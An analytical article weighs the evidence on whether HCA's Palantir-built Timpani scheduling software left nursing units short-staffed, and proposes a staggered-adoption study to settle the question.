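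The nurses who planned the Tampa protest for 2 December told WGCU that the software was meant to cut staff. Whether it left units short-staffed is a separate question, because HCA could have bought it to save on labour without saving anything, or reduced staffing unintentionally.

### What nurses have reported

None of the published complaints seems to name a hospital that uses Timpani and also give the unit and date. Anyone looking up the shift would need at least those three details.

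| Who complained | Complaint | Does the hospital use Timpani? | Date, unit or shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monica Gonzalez, Austin | Nurses are sometimes short-staffed | Hospital not named | None |
| Rebecca Speas, Asheville | It recommends "a skeleton crew" and ignores specialist training | No | None |
| National Nurses United, February 2026 | Schedules are "unsustainable and faulty" | No hospital named | None |
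| Amber Retzloff, Florida | Criticised Timpani in Wired | Yes, since about the end of 2024 | Critical care; hospital not named |
| Nurses in the AI Now Institute's study | One schedule left an intensive care unit badly short | Presumably | Type of unit only |

Gonzalez told an Austin reporter whose story KWBU carried that "sometimes they short-staff them". "They" could mean HCA's managers or the program. HCA runs the St. David's hospitals in central Texas, but the reporter doesn't say whether Gonzalez works at one or whether those hospitals use Timpani.

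Speas's complaint is secondhand because Mission has only the HCA Inspire app. She may, however, have heard a good deal from union colleagues elsewhere.

In its February statement, National Nurses United wrote that Timpani's schedules "ultimately perpetuate the national short-staffing crisis". The union was accusing the schedules of prolonging the shortage, which is a lesser charge than causing it. The statement quotes one HCA nurse, Blaine Walke of Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose, who discusses immigration enforcement but not schedules.

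Retzloff is the best placed of the named witnesses. She works at a hospital that adopted Timpani while she was a nurse, so she may be able to compare the unit before and after. She is also a union leader, which is a reason to want records as well as her account.

The AI Now Institute's study comes closest to systematic testimony. According to 格隆汇, the researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, then a workshop with about 60 nurses. All of them belonged to National Nurses United. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. They were also studying two other tools, so some of the 16 may never have used Timpani. Despite these limits, El Financiero ran a Bloomberg story on the study under the headline *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* ("AI 'enslaves' nurses in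 the United States") (2026).

The intensive care schedule is still the most useful evidence, because it was a single event that can be checked against records. HCA should have the draft that Timpani produced, the version the manager posted and the list of nurses who came in. If the draft was already short, and nurses on the unit were free to work, the software made a bad schedule. One such schedule wouldn't establish a pattern, but it would be the first confirmed fault.

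Susan, the nurse in Wells and Park's report on the study, is a composite and shouldn't count as another case. The scheduling system in her story "decides how many and which nurses should work each shift", which is more than HCA has said Timpani does.

Nurses who like Timpani haven't answered the question either. Kalli Lynch praised the software in HCA Healthcare's magazine but didn't say whether her neonatal unit had enough nurses after adopting it. Her team is also fairly small, and scheduling gets harder as teams grow, according to the same article.

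### Replies from HCA and Palantir

HCA has replied several times without giving a staffing figure. In August, Mission's spokesperson, Nancy Lindell, wrote that the union "inaccurately describes" Timpani, according to Cardinal & Pine. She added that HCA's nurses helped create it and that it helps to "optimize patient care teams", though nurses may still consider the teams HCA calls optimal too small.

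HCA responded to the AI Now study by saying that the software's effectiveness can't be measured by the opinions of 16 union members, and that it has saved nursing managers a great deal of time, 格隆汇 reported. HCA is right that 16 people's accounts can't show how widespread the problems are. But one honest witness is enough to raise the question of whether the intensive care unit was left short, and HCA can check that. The time managers save on paperwork doesn't show whether units had enough nurses.

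More than two years before the August protests, after nurses rallied in Florida, HCA spokesperson Trip Farmer told Orlando Weekly, "Our staffing is safe and appropriate." He was responding to complaints about short staffing in general, and the newspaper's report doesn't mention Timpani.

Palantir does not seem to have replied publicly to the staffing claim. It has answered critics about Medicaid records, the NHS and its work for ICE, but those answers don't concern the number of nurses in HCA units. MaineHealth's defence of its contract, which concerns insurance claims, isn't relevant either. Palantir may regard staffing levels as its customer's business. That would be reasonable, but somewhat inconsistent with advertising nurse staffing as one of the things its software does.

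### The same complaints before Timpani

In 2021, before HCA started working with Palantir, nurses at four of its Florida hospitals demonstrated over short staffing. The union said administrators kept "violating their own staffing guidelines" and cutting support staff, according to WUSF's *Nurses Call On HCA To Address Staffing Shortage*. Adriana Cuazo, an intensive care nurse at Osceola Regional Medical Center, had just worked a twelve-hour night with no break. Her unit was so short-staffed that it had borrowed nurses from paediatric intensive care. HCA replied that the union "continues to attack hospitals across the country" and that it was still recruiting and training nurses.

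Elisabeth Mathieu, an emergency nurse at Osceola, said in 2021 that she normally worked twelve hours without a break. Around the end of 2024 she made much the same complaint to Orlando Weekly. By then the nurses had a new contract that limited floating, and she said HCA was breaking it by sending nurses to units they weren't trained for. It isn't known whether Osceola had Timpani at that time, but her account suggests that the old problem had continued, either despite the software or without it.

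Valerie Jean, the nurses' speaker in Nashville, works at Fawcett Memorial in Port Charlotte, one of the other three hospitals in the 2021 protest.

Mission Hospital is an even more useful comparison because, by HCA's account, it still doesn't use Timpani. HCA bought the Mission system in 2019, and nurses held a speak-out in April 2022. National Nurses United's *RNs at Mission Hospital in Asheville, NC demand safe staffing* reports their complaint that HCA was sending heart-monitoring nurses to intensive care or the emergency room without training. Speas makes a very similar charge against Timpani, that it overlooks specialist training, but at Mission people made these assignments without Palantir's software.

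In August 2022 the union said Mission had 1,379 registered nurses, almost a quarter fewer than a year earlier. Davis (2022) wrote in *Mission Hospital Nurses Again Publicly Charge the Administration With ‘Chronic Short Staffing’* that nurses in the behavioural health unit reported two night shifts with two nurses for 23 patients. Lindell, already Mission's spokesperson, answered that the hospital employed more nurses than it had in January. Both claims could be correct, because the union was comparing with the summer of 2021 and Lindell with the following winter. The number of nurses may have dropped sharply in the autumn and then recovered a little.

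Some of Mission's problems began before HCA bought it. Hannah Drummond, an emergency nurse at Mission, told a Senate subcommittee that HCA's staffing cuts had hit labour and delivery departments in the system's smaller hospitals (Drummond, 2024, *Testimony of Hannah Drummond, RN*). But the three news articles she cites for this date from 2015 and 2017, before the sale. Her account of her own department from 2019 onwards is stronger evidence, though she joined in the year of the purchase and so couldn't compare it with long experience under the old owners.

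This history weakens the case against Timpani but doesn't refute it. A hospital that was short of nurses in 2021 could have become shorter still in 2025, and nurses are entitled to complain about both drops. But a short-staffed shift at an HCA hospital can't be treated as a sign of Timpani's effect, because HCA was getting the same complaints when its managers used spreadsheets.

### Other explanations and the records they would leave

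A single shift can be short-staffed for several reasons at once. For example, the 27 patients on the invented medical unit might actually need seven nurses one night because some are very ill, but only four nurses come.

| Step | Nurses | Lost at this step | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' needs, allowing for acuity | 7 | | |
| Staffing grid at the real census of 27 | 6 | 1 | The grid ignores acuity |
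| Staffing grid at the forecast census of 25 | 5 | 1 | The forecast was too low |
| Nurses scheduled | 5 | 0 | |
| Nurses who came | 4 | 1 | One called in sick |

The four nurses have almost seven patients each and may well blame the software. If Timpani supplied the forecast, it accounts for one of the three missing nurses. The person who approved the grid accounts for another, and a stomach bug for the third. A hospital with all five numbers can distinguish these causes, but the nurses on the unit can't.

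Over a few months, each explanation should leave a different trace:

| Explanation | What the hospital's records would show |
|---|---|
| Low staffing targets | Units usually meet their grid, but hours per patient day are low compared with similar units elsewhere |
| Too few nurses hired | Vacant posts, gaps in the very first draft of the schedule, heavy use of overtime and agency staff |
| Forecast error | Short shifts cluster on days when the census was above the forecast |
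| Poor skill matching | Enough nurses in total, but some without the training the patients needed |
| Absences | A full schedule when posted, and fewer people on the time clock |
| A fault in the schedule generator | Drafts below target although qualified nurses were free to work |

Only the last of these is plainly the software's fault. Forecast error would be partly its fault if the forecasts came from Timpani and were worse than the managers' guesses had been. Poor skill matching could come from a bad rule in the program or an outdated nurse profile.

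Scheduling faults can also cause absences and vacancies. A nurse scheduled for six shifts in a row is more likely to call in sick on the sixth or to resign, and the records would then show an absence or a vacancy rather than a scheduling fault. HCA's reported fall in staff turnover is some evidence against this, but it is an average and wouldn't reveal a few units where people were leaving.

Software that scores acuity can create a similar loop. National Nurses United points out that these systems depend on nurses entering notes as they work, which they rarely manage when a unit is short-staffed. If the notes are late, patients look less ill than they are, the score falls and the next shift may get fewer nurses. This is a good argument about acuity software in general, but it applies to Timpani only if Timpani uses such scores, and HCA hasn't explained whether it does.

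The older complaints best fit the explanations about hiring and targets. At Mission, the union complained about the number of nurses on the payroll. In Florida, it said hospitals were missing their own guidelines, so in those cases a lean staffing grid can't have been the whole problem.

HCA and the union disagree about why there were too few nurses. Hospital executives in Florida have blamed a shortage of nurses in the state. Mathieu responded, "We are short-staffed, but there's no shortage of nurses." Wells and Park agree with her, calling the shortage a myth and blaming employers who cut staffing to save money. They may be right, but if HCA is saving money by employing too few nurses, Timpani matters less, because HCA could drop Palantir, keep the same budget and leave the same units short.

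### What the public data show about HCA's staffing

The American government publishes much better data on nurses in nursing homes than in hospitals. Nursing homes must report their daily payroll hours to Medicare, and anyone can look them up. Hospitals file an annual cost report, which gives the number of employees and patient days for the hospital as a whole.

The Service Employees International Union, which also represents HCA workers, used those cost reports to calculate that staffing at HCA's hospitals was about 30% below the national average in 2020, three years before Timpani. But the figure covers all employees, not only nurses. HCA has moved much of its office work to Parallon, so its hospitals may employ fewer clerks without having fewer nurses. The union also chose this comparison while it was in a dispute with HCA over staffing.

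California collects more data. Its hospitals report patient days and the hours registered nurses work in each type of unit every year, so a researcher could calculate hours per patient day for medical and surgical units at HCA's hospitals there. But this would be a poor test of the software's effect, because the state's legal ratios limit how far staffing can fall and HCA hasn't said which of its California hospitals use Timpani.

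After inspections at Mission, Medicare's administrators notified HCA on 6 February 2024 that deficiencies in care put patients in "immediate jeopardy", their gravest category, and gave the company 24 days to correct them or lose federal funding. HCA submitted a plan and regulators lifted the finding, although Drummond says the plan did nothing about understaffing. North Carolina's attorney general had sued HCA in December 2023, alleging that it had broken promises made when it bought the system. HCA denies this. Law360's *NC Attorney General's Clash With HCA Cleared For Trial* reports that the state's business court has cleared the case for trial. The trial could make staffing records public, but they would come from a hospital without Timpani, so they would be useful here mainly as a baseline.

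A union nurse who believes an assignment is unsafe can fill in an objection form, which usually records the unit, the date, the number of patients and the number of nurses. The public testimony lacks these details. The union could count the forms at its 19 HCA hospitals and compare the months before and after each one adopted Timpani. A rise would at most suggest that the software left units short-staffed, because nurses file more forms when their union is running a campaign. But even a few dozen dated forms would be better evidence than anything the union has published so far.

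HCA seems to guard its staffing figures closely. Andrea Leone, a pharmacist at Mission, lost her job after commenting on LinkedIn about vacancies and burnout in her department. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pharmacist sues HCA after firing over LinkedIn post* reports that her lawsuit alleges HCA objected to her disclosing details about staffing ratios and "proprietary information" on how it measures staffing and productivity. Her allegations concern a pharmacy, but if HCA treats nursing the same way, few nurses will risk posting their unit's numbers.

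Nobody appears to have published a comparison of nurse staffing at HCA hospitals before and after Timpani. HCA has the data to make one, and has reported results on managers' time, turnover and requests for days off. Outsiders can't tell whether HCA never looked at nursing hours per patient day, looked and found nothing worth advertising, or found something it preferred to keep quiet.

### Nurse staffing, deaths and missed care

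Drummond told the senators that she had watched patients die because they didn't get the care they needed. Her testimony describes no individual case, so outsiders can't use it to check her claim. But extensive research, some of it good, supports her general point.

The best-known study is *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), by Linda Aiken and colleagues. They surveyed about 10,000 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals and matched the answers to the records of about 232,000 surgical patients. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days.

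On the invented unit with 27 patients, each nurse would have 5.4 patients if five nurses were working and 4.5 if six were. If the unit always ran with five and the Pennsylvania figure applied there, the odds of death would be about 6% higher. About 2% of the patients in the study died, so this increase would mean roughly one more death for every 800 patients. A single night with five nurses would raise the risk far less.

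The study's weakness is that it compares different hospitals at one time, and a hospital that pays for more nurses may also have better surgeons and newer equipment. Jack Needleman and colleagues avoided this problem in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (2011) by studying one large American hospital. They followed nearly 198,000 admissions through 43 units and compared each shift's nursing hours with the hospital's own target for that shift. Each shift a patient spent on a unit at least eight nursing hours below target, the equivalent of one nurse for an eight-hour shift, raised the risk of death by about 2%. Each shift with unusually many admissions, discharges and transfers raised it by 4%, which is a reason to worry about software that speeds up bed turnover without adding nurses.

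Peter Griffiths, whose simulations of lean schedules are described above, led a similar study of 138,000 patients on 32 wards of an English hospital. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (2019) found that each day of below-average registered nurse staffing during the first five days of a stay raised the risk of death by 3%.

Something else, such as a sudden wave of very sick patients, could still have made the short shifts in these studies dangerous. Queensland, in Australia, allows a cleaner comparison because in 2016 it imposed minimum nurse-to-patient ratios on only some of its public hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 of these with 28 others in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (2021). After two years, the odds of dying within 30 days had dropped by 11% at the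 hospitals with ratios and had not changed significantly at the others.

Not every study of this kind finds a benefit. When California brought in its ratios, hospitals that had been below the minimum hired more nurses. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) found no matching improvement in pressure sores or in deaths among patients with complications. The extra nurses may have made less difference than the earlier studies predicted, or the two measures, which come from billing records, may have been too crude to detect an improvement.

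Missed care is the most likely link between understaffing and patient deaths. A nurse with seven patients skips or delays some tasks, and eventually one of them is a check that would have caught an infection. Jane Ball and colleagues tested this in *Post-operative mortality, missed care and nurse staffing in nine countries* (2018), using data on 422,730 surgical patients at 300 European hospitals. They asked nurses which necessary tasks they had left undone on their last shift for lack of time. A ten-point rise in the percentage of care missed was associated with 16% higher odds of death, and missed care seemed to account for much of the link between staffing and deaths.

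Taken together, the research makes it very likely that some patients die because units are short of registered nurses. Timpani's effect on staffing is therefore important to establish, but none of these studies involves it, so they can't show what that effect is.

### A test that would settle it

HCA introduced Timpani in waves from 2023, and about 60 of its hospitals still don't have it. This unintentionally created most of the conditions for a good experiment, because at any point since then, some hospitals had the software while others with the same owner and much the same policies did not yet have it.

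The main measure would be hours per patient day for registered nurses, unit by unit, leaving out charge nurses without patients and new staff in training. A researcher would compare the change at hospitals that adopted Timpani with the change over the same months at hospitals that hadn't yet:

effect = (after − before, with Timpani) − (after − before, without it)

With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

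| Medical units | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopted Timpani | 4.9 hours | 4.6 hours | −0.3 |
| Hospitals still waiting | 4.9 hours | 4.8 hours | −0.1 |
| **Effect of adoption** | | | **−0.2** |

The union can attribute to Timpani only 12 of the 18 minutes of nursing lost per patient day in the first row, because the second row shows that six were being lost anyway. Those 12 minutes add up to 5.4 hours a day on a unit with 27 patients, or nearly half of one nurse's shift.

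Staffing rises and falls for many local reasons, so a comparison of only two hospitals would be nearly useless. If these yearly changes typically varied by 18 minutes from one hospital to another, a comparison of 60 hospitals with 60 others would have a margin of error of about 6 minutes. It could easily detect a loss of 12 minutes but would probably miss a loss of 3.

The average can also stay the same while the number of short shifts, which nurses care about most, changes. If Timpani replaced eight nurses on Tuesday and four on Saturday with six on each day, the average wouldn't change, but there would be one fewer short shift. The test should therefore also count shifts that fell at least one nurse below target, using the same target before and after. Otherwise, a hospital could report fewer short shifts simply by adopting a staffing grid with lower targets.

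To find the cause of any drop, the researcher would need four more numbers for each shift: the target number of nurses, the number in Timpani's first draft of the schedule, the number on the schedule the manager posted, and the number who worked. Hospitals without Timpani have all of these except the draft. If worked hours fell because the targets fell, whoever set the targets is responsible. If the targets held steady and the drafts fell below them while nurses were available, the nurses are right to blame the software.

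Timpani's effect is hardest to separate from that of central staffing. If a hospital got Timpani and handed its sick calls to Parallon's coordinators in the same month, its figures would show the combined effect. HCA knows when each hospital made each change, and a researcher could estimate the two effects separately wherever the dates are far enough apart. A similar problem would arise if HCA had given Timpani first to hospitals that were already cutting staff, or to the best-run ones. Comparing the trends at those hospitals with trends at the others over the two years before adoption would reveal this, as the Health Foundation's comparison did for OPTICA in England.

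HCA couldn't reasonably refuse such a study on privacy grounds, because it needs counts of patients and hours of work, not patients' names or diagnoses, and code numbers can replace nurses' names. An outside university would have to run it, since neither side would trust a result the other had produced. The university should publish its method before seeing the data. Even without HCA's cooperation, the union could begin by publishing its objection forms with the names removed. The first file for HCA to provide could be the draft intensive care unit schedule that the nurses described to the AI Now Institute.
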